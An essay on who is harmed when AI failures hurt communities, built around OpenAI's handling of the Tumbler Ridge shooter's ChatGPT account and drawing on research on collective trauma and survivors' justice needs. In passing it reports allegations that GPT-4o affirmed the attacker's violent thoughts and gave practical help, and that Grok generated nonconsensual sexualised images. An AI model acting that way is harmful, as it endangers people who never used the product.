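# Whose Interests Count When AI Failures Harm Communities

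## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the question it raises

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town in northern British Columbia, Canada. Six of them died at the local secondary school. Ten days later OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, said publicly that it had banned an account of the attacker's in June 2025 over content about violence. The company had considered telling the police at the time but decided against it. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government have since sued OpenAI, which is fighting the suits.

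Tumbler Ridge had 2,399 residents at the 2021 census, so the attack killed about one person in every 300. The school lost five of its 191 students. The mayor, Darryl Krakowka, expected to know every victim. Yet only some of the people whose lives the attack changed can bring a claim against anyone. The case matters outside British Columbia because an AI company's failure can harm far more people than can hold the company accountable.

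### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI runs software over ChatGPT conversations to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case because the user might commit violence. Staff investigate a small number of cases further and rate the risk against set criteria. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. Otherwise the matter normally stays between OpenAI and the user.

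That description dates from April 2026, but the process seems to have been similar ten months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the June 2025 events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI labelled the activity "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

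Over several days, the attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided not to. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its report. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. The company went to the police only over a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and its leaders judged that these conversations did not meet that threshold. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action.

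O'Leary wrote in the letter that by February 2026 OpenAI had loosened its criteria, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts, to allow for users who may be dangerous even though they never mention a target, a means or a time. Under the looser criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would refer the same account to the police. O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months" before the letter, so the change probably at least began before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether anyone rechecked the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter criteria. If someone had, this account might have come up again before the attack.

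### The attack and the ten days after it

The attacker got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

On 10 February the attacker killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she had been a student, and killed five children aged 12 and 13 and an education assistant before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia says 27 people were wounded. Two of them were shot, including a 12-year-old girl who has a permanent brain injury.

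Much of what is public about OpenAI's next steps comes from a provincial statement reported in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). On 11 February, the day after the attack, a provincial representative met OpenAI officials to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting arranged weeks before. On 12 February the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force that polices the town, and the province put the two in touch. The province said OpenAI did not tell any member of the government during these exchanges that it might hold evidence about the shootings. An RCMP spokesman confirmed, in a report carried by radio station CKOM, that the company had contacted police only after the attack.

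The public learned of the banned account on 20 February, from the Journal's reporting and OpenAI's statement that day. Federal ministers called company representatives to a meeting the following Tuesday. O'Leary's letter came two days later, with promises of a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, as Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

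### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI has stated or confirmed the flag, the review, the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account. The plaintiffs accept these core facts, and the dispute is mainly over the further claims they make.

The accounts differ on what staff told their managers. OpenAI says people considered a referral and concluded that the case did not meet the threshold. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the families who sued in April allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but leaders only deactivated the account. If the families are right, leaders rejected correct advice from their own safety staff, which is a quite different failure from debating a hard case and misjudging it.

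The two sides also disagree about how much the company knew. Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) describes the first civil claim, in which the girl's parents alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty event. O'Leary maintains that the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The conversations should settle part of this dispute, but OpenAI fought to keep them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered them released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives.

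The families separately claim that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model the attacker used, was a defective product because it went along with violent thoughts when it should have challenged them or pointed the user to real help. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence. Two Mother Jones articles in the autumn, one drawing on several unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had given the attacker practical help. If that is right, OpenAI bears some responsibility even if its decision about the police was reasonable.

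It is unclear whether a call to the police would have changed anything. Officers had already gone to the household several times over the attacker's mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had at some point seized firearms from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. US prosecutors also allege that a man in Washington State discussed the plan with the attacker online from November 2025 until the day of the attack. OpenAI was therefore one of several parties that had some warning, which weakens any claim that the company alone could have stopped the attack. But a tip in June 2025 would have reached a force that had visited only weeks or months before, and so had more reason than most to take it seriously. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who is sceptical of the suits, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

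No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations is true. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

### What an AI developer can see

An AI developer can learn more about what a person is thinking than a gun shop, which sees a purchase, or a phone company, which carries calls without listening to them. People type out their thoughts to an AI product at length, sometimes over many days, and the company's software searches what they write for signs of danger. The company can therefore come across a warning that no relative, teacher or police officer has seen. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had only part of the relevant information, but the police did not have that part. Laura Huey, a sociologist at Western University in Ontario, told Global News that technology has outrun the ability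 of police to keep watch, so the public relies heavily on commercial companies, whose interest is ultimately in "protecting their assets and their business".

The company's response to a warning then affects people who have nothing to do with the account. The students in the school library were at risk whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. The same was true in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* compares the two cases. In both, an American company made the safety decision alone, and no Canadian regulator had the power to examine it.

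Referring users to the police by mistake also harms people who have no say in the decision. O'Leary gave the privacy of "hundreds of millions of users" as a reason for caution about referrals. At that scale, a rule that wrongly sent police to one user in every 100,000 would send them to thousands of people, which supports at least some caution. Some of them would be novelists, and others would be unhappy people who had confided an ugly thought because they did not mean to act on it. It is hard to say where the threshold should sit, but the people on either side of it had no part in setting it. Tim Marple, who once worked on spotting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that the case shows the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety with the leadership of such a company. Goldman worries that heavy regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them, and that suits like these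 are a poor way to regulate speech.

### The harm, and what people may ask for

Direct victims are the easiest to identify: the people an attack kills or injures, those who were present, and anyone whose own rights were violated. In Tumbler Ridge, that means the dead, the wounded, and the students who barricaded classroom doors with tables. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

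Community harm is damage to what people share, such as trust, institutions, safety or public services, beyond the sum of the individual injuries. The school is the clearest example. Within days, the district superintendent did not expect students to return to the building, and classes moved to portable units. The province has said it wants its legal action to help pay for rebuilding in the community, including a new school. The community shares that loss, which will also affect some children who were in primary school on the day of the attack.

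Diffuse harm is harm spread so widely or thinly that few or none of the people affected can prove a loss worth suing over. The Grok images are an example. Some of the women in them can show exactly what happened and how it harmed them. Many others probably cannot show who made the picture or who saw it, and some will never learn that it exists. The total harm may be enormous even though hardly anyone has a case that a lawyer would take.

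Redress means anything done to address a harm after it happens. Survivors most often ask for four things. Acknowledgment is a public statement, by those responsible or by an authority, of what happened and that it was wrong. Altman's letter was an attempt at one. Accountability means that those responsible have to explain what they did and face consequences for it. The order to release the chat logs is a step toward an explanation, and a verdict against the company would be a consequence. Prevention means making a repeat less likely, for example through the direct line to Canadian police that O'Leary promised. Compensation is money or support for what people have lost, and for the girl with the brain injury it would have to cover a lifetime of care.

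A person can have one of these four demands met without the others. A company can pay a settlement and admit nothing, or it can apologise and carry on as before. People with no claim in court can also make these demands. A student who stayed home ill on 10 February may want to know why nobody called the police just as much as one who was in the library.

Courts, though, mostly hear individuals who can prove an injury of their own. The families and the wounded can sue, however slowly, and the province has gone to court too. OpenAI's decisions also affect the rest of the town, the children who will start grade 7 there in the coming years, and the users whose private conversations police would see under a stricter rule. Most of these people have no case to bring. The question is who, if anyone, has to answer to them, and how.

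## Who is harmed, and whose interests count

Most people in Tumbler Ridge were not at the school on 10 February, but the attack may still have harmed them. The idea that a disaster can injure a community as well as the people in it comes mainly from Kai Erikson, an American sociologist who studied the survivors of a flood in West Virginia. On 26 February 1972, a coal company's crude dam burst above Buffalo Creek, a mountain hollow of small mining settlements. The wave of black waste killed 125 people and, according to the New York Times article *Are Americans Experiencing Collective Trauma?*, carried off homes, churches and roads.

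Erikson arrived the next year to help the survivors' lawyers in their suit against the company. Many residents were grieving or reliving the flood in flashbacks, which Erikson called individual trauma. Erikson also noticed damage to the ties between residents and called it collective trauma, a "blow to the basic tissues of social life" (quoted in de Young, *Collective Trauma*). People in the hollow had relied on kin and neighbours. *Disaster at Buffalo Creek* (1976) describes how they became disoriented and apathetic once they lost those ties, and "seemed to have forgotten how to care for one another". Even residents whose own house and family came through the flood could be badly hurt by losing those ties. Treating survivors one at a time may not be enough, because the neighbours who would normally help a person recover need help themselves.

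Buffalo Creek is a single case, and Erikson was working for one side in a lawsuit. The flood also destroyed the settlements, while the houses in Tumbler Ridge still stand. A shared shock can bring people together as well as drive them apart, so we can't assume that Tumbler Ridge has suffered collective trauma in Erikson's sense.

### How far the harm reaches

The best measurements of how the harm from school shootings spreads come from the United States. In *Local exposure to school shootings and youth antidepressant use* (2020), Rossin-Slater, Schnell and colleagues studied 44 shootings between 2008 and 2013 by counting the antidepressant prescriptions that doctors and other providers wrote for people under 20. They compared providers within five miles of each school with providers 10 to 15 miles away, from two years before the shooting to two years after. The more distant providers indicate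 what would probably have happened near the school without a shooting.

At least one victim died in 15 of the 44 shootings. Near those schools, monthly prescriptions rose from 7.7 to 9.5 for every 1,000 young people, while further away they rose from 8.1 to 9.1. After adjusting for general trends and for lasting differences between places, Rossin-Slater and colleagues estimated that a fatal shooting raised prescriptions by about 21 percent over two years. The increase appeared within six months and had not faded by the end of the second year. They found no significant change after the 29 shootings in which no victim died.

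Prescriptions measure treatment, so part of the rise could come from parents and doctors looking harder for signs of depression. They also leave out young people who got only therapy or no help at all. The rise was smaller where there were more psychologists and social workers, though that finding comes from only 12 counties. The five-mile circle includes the school's own students, so the study cannot separate them from other young people nearby. Still, in a town as small as Tumbler Ridge, nearly everyone lives within five miles of the school.

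Three of the same researchers also worked on *Trauma at School* (Cabral, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses Texas records to follow students from school into college and work. It covers 32 shootings at public schools during school hours between 1995 and 2016, and matches each school with two similar ones that had no shooting. Students' absences rose by 12.5 percent after a shooting, and the share who repeated a grade more than doubled, from about one percent.

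To measure long-term effects, Cabral and colleagues compared students enrolled at the time of eight high-school shootings from 1998 to 2006 with students who had attended the same schools five years earlier. Those who had been in grades 9 to 11 during the shootings earned $2,622 (11.3 percent) less a year at ages 24 to 26. The study covers everyone enrolled, whether or not they saw or heard anything. Teachers and classroom aides also left at a higher rate afterwards, which may be one way a shooting harms students who were nowhere near it.

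None of the Texas attacks was a mass shooting, and 11 of the 32 were suicides, so the results may not apply to Tumbler Ridge. The closest comparison is probably the 2011 massacre on the Norwegian island of Utøya. Cabral and colleagues cite research that found survivors earned 12 percent less than similar young people, despite substantial support from the Norwegian government.

Cabral and colleagues estimate the lifetime loss of earnings at about $100,000 per student, assuming that the gap lasts until age 64. If that figure applied to the 186 surviving students of Tumbler Ridge Secondary, they would lose nearly $19 million in total. Hardly any of them could prove their share in court, because nobody can know what a particular student would otherwise have earned.

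The effects in Texas shrank quickly with distance. At the two schools nearest the one where the shooting happened, absences rose about half as much as they did there, and the increase was only marginally significant. Cabral and colleagues found no effect at the fifth and sixth nearest schools. But studies that compare nearby places with distant ones cannot detect harm that affects everyone equally.

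In *Silent echoes*, Mishra and Coleman (2026) looked for that kind of harm by combining about 1.09 million responses to a US Census Bureau survey with the dates of 17 public mass shootings in 2022 and 2023. After a shooting, the share of adults nationwide who screened positive was about 0.6 percentage points higher for anxiety and about 0.4 points higher for depression. If the effect is real, it amounts to more than a million people, but the evidence is weak. All respondents in a survey round were classed together as exposed or unexposed, so the study effectively compares only 20 rounds, 11 of which followed a shooting. Other news during those weeks could produce a gap that small.

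Mishra and Coleman also found that depression rose less when more of the victims were Black. They could not tell why, but suggested unequal media attention as a possible cause. Whatever the cause, public distress is a poor guide to whose interests count, because relying on it would make a death matter less if fewer strangers noticed it.

### Individual losses and losses in common

All the harm in these studies falls on individuals, such as one student who earns less and another who needs medication. The total may be enormous, but it is only the sum of individual harms. Erikson thought a community can lose something beyond that sum, though philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

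Individualists hold that only persons have interests, because only a person's life can go well or badly. On this view, when people say that Tumbler Ridge is grieving, they mean that many people there are grieving, and the harm to the community is the sum of the harms to those people.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some goods exist only in common. One of his examples is a tolerant society. Nobody can own a private share of it or provide it to some members but not others.

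In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. A company, a court or a council can form judgments by a settled procedure and act on them, and those judgments can differ from its members' own. For example, a council of three might be deciding whether to demand money from a company. All three members agree that the company should pay only if it acted wrongly and the wrong made a difference.

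| | Did the company act wrongly? | Did that make a difference? | Should the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the council accepts each reason for making the company pay, but a majority also opposes making it pay. To be consistent with those reasons, the council has to adopt a conclusion that two of its three members reject. So counting the members' views on the final question isn't enough to work out the council's view.

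Suppose a town's only secondary school closes for good. Students have to travel further, teachers lose their jobs and houses lose value. An individualist can account for these harms by adding up each person's losses. But the town also loses a shared place where its teenagers get to know one another and where half the adults once went. No resident could have had such a place alone, which makes it a collective good of the kind Raz had in mind.

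The individualist can reply that these things matter only because residents enjoy them, so each resident's loss of them belongs in the sum too. This is right, but the total depends on how the losses are counted. Say the school has 190 students and the district will close it if the number falls below 100. After a shooting, families with one child each start moving away. The school stays open after the first 90 leave and closes after the 91st. Someone who assessed each departure separately would find almost no harm in any of the first 90. To get the right answer, one has to compare how well off everybody is with the school and without it.

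Counted like that, the total may be the same whichever side is right. Raz too thought that collective goods matter because of what they contribute to people's lives, and List and Pettit do not claim that a group's interests matter apart from people's interests. The two sides still disagree over who holds the claim. Raz argued that one person's interest in a collective good is usually too slight to put anyone else under a duty. A district does not have to keep a school open for a single family, for example, but the interests of a whole town may be enough to require it, and the right then belongs to the residents as a group.

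Community harm seems best understood as harm to people that largely disappears when a court divides it into individual claims. Some of those people are missing from any list of claimants, such as the children who would have started at a lost school in ten years' time. There is a risk of counting the loss twice, however. If a company pays for a new school, it should not also compensate each resident for losing the old one.

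The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha made a similar distinction for AI. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and gives the example of a facial-recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of colour. Each person who faces discrimination because of the system suffers individual harm. Smuha uses "collective harm" differently from Erikson, to mean the sum of these individual harms across the affected group. Societal harm is a setback to the interest everyone has, including people the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Community harm is closest to Smuha's societal harm, but on the scale of a town.

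Smuha gives three reasons why individual lawsuits rarely address this kind of harm. People may not know that an AI system was involved, or may be unable to prove it. The loss to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. And a user can consent to a practice that harms someone else. The first reason nearly applied in Tumbler Ridge. Without the Wall Street Journal's report on the banned account, the families might not have known they had grounds to sue OpenAI.

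The European Union has passed its AI Act since Smuha wrote about gaps in European law, but Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) still finds one. In the Board's *Collective Societal Risks*, its adviser Heidi Lund argues that the EU's rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

### Who has a claim, and who should have a say

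Lawsuits over injuries largely follow an idea called corrective justice, which goes back to Aristotle. A party that wrongs another owes the victim repair for the loss the wrong caused, so the plaintiff has to show that the defendant wronged them in particular. A shopkeeper in Tumbler Ridge who lost customers after the attack has suffered a loss, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI wronged the shopkeeper. The student who stayed home ill is in much the same position.

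Without this limit, a single mistake could make a person liable to everyone its consequences ever reached, and a child with a brain injury might have to compete for the same money with thousands of people who had lost a little. But the limit also means that a wrongdoer pays nothing for harm that it spreads widely enough. And corrective justice applies only once someone has suffered a wrong, so it has no bearing on who should have helped decide, in June 2025, when OpenAI calls the police.

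Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, which is called the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024) trace the principle back to Roman law in *The All-Affected Principle*. OpenAI's decision turned out to affect the students of Tumbler Ridge more than almost anyone, and they had no influence over it.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2024) uses the principle to question why people share a government with their neighbours in particular. He argues that people who live close together used to affect one another most often, most deeply and in the most ways, so it made sense for them to decide things together. Proximity was only ever a rough stand-in for being affected, and it has become a bad one now that people can do so much to others far away. For example, a company in San Francisco can affect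 a town in northern British Columbia. Goodin's argument is about votes in government, but other contributors to the same volume extend the principle to decisions by companies.

The principle has no obvious limit. Nobody knows in advance whom a decision will affect, so Goodin, as Fung and Gray report, would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. A rule about when to report a ChatGPT user could affect anyone who uses the product or lives near someone who does, so the people of Tumbler Ridge would have no more say than anyone else. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available test of whom a democracy should include, but he noticed that it seemed to support a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should take part in US elections.

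The principle can be limited in several ways. Some theorists would count only especially important interests, such as freedom from domination. Others would weight people's votes, and Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that does so in proportion to how strongly the decision affects each person. Fung and Gray point out that something like this already happens in parent-teacher associations, which normally admit a school's parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighbourhood. Affected people could also have a right to speak at a hearing instead of a vote, or the decision-maker could have a duty to examine the effects on them.

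Weighting does not help much here, because the residents of Tumbler Ridge stood out only after the attack, long after the decision. In June 2025 they had no more at stake in OpenAI's threshold than the residents of any other small town. A more modest use of the principle that Fung and Gray describe, as an early warning, seems more promising. When a decision threatens people's vital interests and they cannot influence it, something has probably gone wrong, even if the principle does not settle what to do about it. OpenAI's threshold was clearly such a decision.

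### The interests in Tumbler Ridge

The bereaved and the wounded have the strongest claims, but they do not all need the same things. The girl with the brain injury needs money for care early. A parent whose child died may care more about learning what happened inside OpenAI. If the company offered a generous settlement on condition that its documents stayed secret, some families might have good reason to accept and others to refuse. The relatives of the attacker's mother and half-brother are bereaved too, and some of them are also related to the attacker. They may see a memorial or a public hearing differently from the families of the children who died at the school.

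The 30 witnesses who sued in September are students and staff of the school. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), they want punitive damages, measures to prevent future incidents, and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The measures would also be useful to people who are not suing, as would the documents if they became public. But a witness can give up those demands in exchange for money, and other residents could not prevent it.

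Those other residents want a school that works and a town where people still want to live. Some may want the cameras to go away, but every new filing brings the attack back into the news. Taxpayers across British Columbia share the cost of rebuilding and have an interest in making OpenAI cover it. They also have an interest in keeping the school cheap, even if the town would benefit from a better one. Any money from the province's legal action would go to the province, not directly to the town.

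The sharpest conflict is between future victims, whom a lower threshold for calling the police might save, and ChatGPT users, who would lose some privacy. Neither group is well placed to argue its case. Nobody can name the future victims, so they cannot organise. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) observes that thinly spread harms rarely produce organised parties. Users are numerous, but each has only a small stake. In practice OpenAI has spoken for their privacy, and it has its own reasons to want few referrals, since each one takes staff time and might drive customers away.

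These groups also overlap. The antidepressant study suggests that many teenagers near a fatal shooting will be in distress for years, and some of them will probably type frightening things into a chatbot. A survivor in Tumbler Ridge who writes about revenge or guns is the kind of user a stricter rule would report. So even someone who cared only about the people of Tumbler Ridge would have to weigh safety against privacy.

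### Who may speak for the town

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) found that when AI systems did visible harm to particular people, those people usually objected themselves. Public-interest groups sometimes acted on behalf of whole populations when the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute. These groups can bring complaints that nobody else would, but the people they speak for have not chosen them.

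In Tumbler Ridge the bereaved families have the most moral authority, but they have no mandate from the other residents, and their lawyers work only for them. The province has a mandate from millions of voters, very few of whom live in the town. The town council is the only body that the residents themselves elect. It is also an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because it has a procedure for making decisions and the means to act on them. The community as a whole has neither, so anyone who claims to speak for it should have to explain who authorised them.

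Electing a council does not fully settle whose interests count, because children cannot vote and the students have as much at stake as anyone. The council could also outvote the bereaved, who are few, on matters that are much more important to them than to the majority. Weighting votes by how strongly the attack affected each person would avoid that, but it would require someone to rank people's grief.

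It would be more sensible to divide the decisions. Each family should have the main say over what becomes public about its own child. The council could decide about the school and a memorial, as long as it hears from students first. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest a check that would help here: compare the people a plan claims to serve with the people who were in the room when it was drawn up. A legislature or regulator, rather than the families or the council, should set the rule for reporting users to the police, because it also affects people elsewhere.

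If Erikson was right about Buffalo Creek, a badly damaged community may lose some of its ability to organise and speak for itself. Officials or company representatives who consult a town in the first few months after a failure might hear very little, and they should not take that as agreement.

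## What survivors and communities ask for

Finding out what a harmed community needs requires asking its members, and the answers depend on which members are asked, when, and what choices they are given. Researchers have mostly asked survivors of rape, domestic violence, war and dictatorship. In those cases the wrongdoer was usually a person or state that intended harm, so the findings may not apply to a company that decided against calling the police.

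### Survivors of sexual and domestic violence

For *Justice From the Victim's Perspective*, the Harvard psychiatrist Judith Herman (2005) interviewed 22 people. Most had survived sexual or domestic violence, and two were supporting a wife or sister who had survived a rape. Herman asked them open questions about what had happened, how they had sought redress and what it would take to set things right.

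The survivors all wanted validation, meaning that other people accepted that the crime had happened and had done harm. They also wanted vindication, meaning that their community clearly condemned the crime. Almost all would have liked the offender to confess, but mainly because they thought their families would not believe them otherwise. Bystanders' opinions mattered to them at least as much as the offender's.

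The survivors gave punishment a lower priority than one might expect. Only five clearly wanted the offender to suffer. Nine thought that at least one of their abusers belonged in prison, because they expected him to hurt someone else. Most often the survivors wanted the offender exposed for what he was, and after that they wanted safety for themselves and other potential victims. Only five mentioned reconciliation or forgiveness as a goal.

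The survivors split about evenly over apologies. Some thought a sincere one would be worth more than anything else the offender could give. Others saw apologies as a trick to win sympathy. One woman heard the man who raped her express regret at his sentencing and later learned that he was trying to overturn his guilty plea.

Herman found these people through lawyers, victim advocates and word of mouth, and ten of them had advanced degrees or professional training, so we can't use the counts to estimate what survivors in general want. But other small studies have reached similar conclusions about recognition. For *Kaleidoscopic Justice*, McGlynn and Westmarland interviewed 20 survivors of sexual violence in Britain, whose ideas of justice included consequences, recognition, dignity and voice.

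The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Tamarit (2018), in *Victims of child sexual abuse*, interviewed 23 adults and found that their expectations of the courts centred on a prison sentence. Tamarit interprets this demand as a largely symbolic request for recognition, which the courts are poorly equipped to give. That may be right, but it also makes it easy to discount what people say they want. If a survivor asks for a prison sentence, it seems safest to assume they want one, whatever else they want it to express.

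Kathleen Daly, a criminologist at Griffith University in Australia, has turned findings like these into a list of five justice interests. Participation means having a part in how the case proceeds. Voice means being able to describe what happened, and what it did to you, in a significant setting. The other three are validation, vindication and offender accountability. Griffith University quotes Daly as arguing that we should ask whether a response meets these needs, rather than whether victims are satisfied with it. This seems sensible, since a survivor who expected nothing might be satisfied with very little.

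Daly's list overlaps only partly with the four demands of acknowledgment, accountability, prevention and compensation. Both include accountability, and Daly's validation and vindication are kinds of acknowledgment, but Daly's list omits prevention and compensation. It adds participation and voice, which concern how a process treats survivors. The Australian Institute of Family Studies examined the accounts of 22 survivors of sexual assault and identified their needs as information, validation, voice and control. A company could meet all four demands through a private deal between lawyers and still leave survivors feeling that nobody had listened to them.

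### Anger at those who could have stopped it

Herman's study bears most directly on OpenAI where it covers people who enabled the offender or stood by. Most of the survivors thought these people shared the responsibility, and some thought the enablers were at least as responsible as the offender. One man who had been molested by a Catholic priest said his rage was at the church hierarchy, which knew the priest was dangerous and kept sending him to places where he would be with children.

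Herman's *Truth and Repair* (2023), excerpted on Literary Hub, describes a manifesto that other survivors of abuse in the Boston church wrote in 2003. Their first request was that the hierarchy admit, publicly and in writing, its guilt in knowingly moving abusive priests from parish to parish.

Ross Cheit, a lawyer and professor, sued a choir because the director of its summer camp had abused him when Cheit was a boy. The damages gave him a powerful sense of vindication, but he also wanted the choir to write to everyone who had attended the camp, because the director had abused many other boys. According to Herman, the lawyers seemed puzzled by this request, and Cheit was told that such a letter was not a remedy for his claim. He was asking for redress for a whole group, but the suit could deal only with his own injury.

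### After war and dictatorship

A much larger body of research covers transitional justice, the measures a country takes to deal with mass abuses after a war or dictatorship, such as trials, truth commissions and reparations. *Accountability for Atrocities* (Peters and Esala, 2026), a review for the American charity the Center for Victims of Torture, covers the 103 studies of individuals or communities among 674 articles published between 2010 and 2024. Interviews and focus groups were the most common method, followed by surveys. Sub-Saharan Africa and Europe accounted for more than half of the studies.

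In most surveys, including those in Cambodia, Colombia and Zimbabwe, a majority supports proposals for seeking justice. Support is usually weaker once people have lived with the results. In several countries, many people felt that trials, truth commissions and reparations programmes had made little difference to their lives, and some had never heard of them. In Sierra Leone, many had expected the process to bring peace, by which they meant clinics, schools and roads. Peters and Esala found more promising results for apologies, local ceremonies, memorials and the recovery and reburial of the dead, though few researchers have studied these.

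The 103 studies used very different methods, and most covered a single country, so a count of positive and negative findings would mean little. But it seems clear that people's stated support for a proposal is a poor predictor of whether they will value it later.

*Analysing the justice needs of Rwandan female victim-survivors of conflict-related sexual violence* (Rafferty, 2020) draws on interviews with 23 women whose cases had gone before gacaca, the local courts that tried suspects after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The women most valued truth-telling, consequences for the perpetrators, admissions of responsibility and safety. They also wanted the chance to take part, information about their cases and a safe setting in which to speak.

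The courts convicted all but one of the women's attackers, with sentences from 20 years to life. The women could take part in several ways, and they especially appreciated the trauma counsellors. But few of the men confessed or apologised, and the courts provided no compensation for sexual violence. Even with these convictions, the women's most pressing problems after the trials were poor health and material hardship.

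The women may have had a better experience than most. A counsellor who ran therapy groups for survivors introduced them to Rafferty, and the rules called for judges to hear sexual violence cases in private. Peters and Esala report a nationally representative survey in which people who had testified in gacaca had higher levels of depression and post-traumatic stress than people who had not, after adjusting for other causes of poor mental health.

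### Trauma and the demand for trials

Trauma itself may affect what people ask for. In *Forgive and forget?*, Pham, Shay and Vinck (2026) analysed data from about 6,400 Ethiopians, probably from the *Ethiopia Peace and Justice Survey 2023* (Pham, Metekia and colleagues, 2023), which covered 6,689 adults across all of the country's regions. They found that victims with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were roughly twice as likely to say that they personally needed trials, and about three times as likely to consider them necessary.

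Pham, Shay and Vinck used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a link between two things runs through a third. They found that the demand for trials came from a personal moral need, not from a belief that trials would deter future crimes or bring peace. Victims without PTSD also demanded trials at unexpectedly high rates.

Earlier research pointed the other way. Ng, López and colleagues (2017) cite studies in Rwanda, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kosovo and Cambodia in which people with PTSD had less positive attitudes to trials. Their own research in South Sudan suggested that people with PTSD may prioritize ending the violence through reconciliation, while people who had lived through more traumatic events were more inclined to punish. I expect some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies asked, since a person can have a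 low opinion of the available trials and still feel a strong need for a trial.

 

The direction of cause is uncertain too. Këllezi, Wakefield and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of holistic justice on the long term experiences and well-being*, combined fieldwork in four places in Kosova five years after the war with 61 interviews in Kosova, Northern Ireland and Albania two to three decades after the violence. Survivors felt that a lack of justice, both for the abuses and in how they were treated in the present, was a major influence on their wellbeing. If they are right, the Ethiopian pattern could partly arise because symptoms last longer in people who have seen nobody held to account. A one-time survey cannot separate the two explanations.

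### Why priorities differ

What survivors ask for depends partly on what they have lost. For the *Ukraine Justice and Accountability Survey 2024*, Vinck, Mysiv and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,003 adults across Ukraine by phone in late 2023, and 2,500 in person in five large cities, including 500 who had fled their homes because of the 2022 invasion. When asked separately about trials, truth, memorials, the search for missing people and reparations, between 75 and 96 percent of each group called each of them very important. The groups differed only when people had to say which of three should come first.

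| What should come first? | Nationwide | City residents | Displaced people in the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparations | 53% | 59% | 69% |
| Establishing the truth | 23% | 17% | 12% |
| Trials | 19% | 19% | 15% |

Only 6 or 7 percent of each group would accept purely symbolic reparations. The phone survey had a response rate of 9 percent, so the nationwide figures are less reliable than they look. Vinck and colleagues think the emphasis on reparations partly reflects the urgent needs of people in the middle of a war.

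Poverty does not always explain such results. Aloyo, Dancy and Dutton (2022), in *Retributive or reparative justice?*, found that victims and witnesses of mass violence in Kenya generally preferred prosecutions to reparations, whatever their income. The Kenyans had to say which mattered more, whereas a Ukrainian who wants reparations first may still expect trials later. Together, the two surveys suggest that urgent need affects the order in which people want things more than whether they want the wrongdoer punished.

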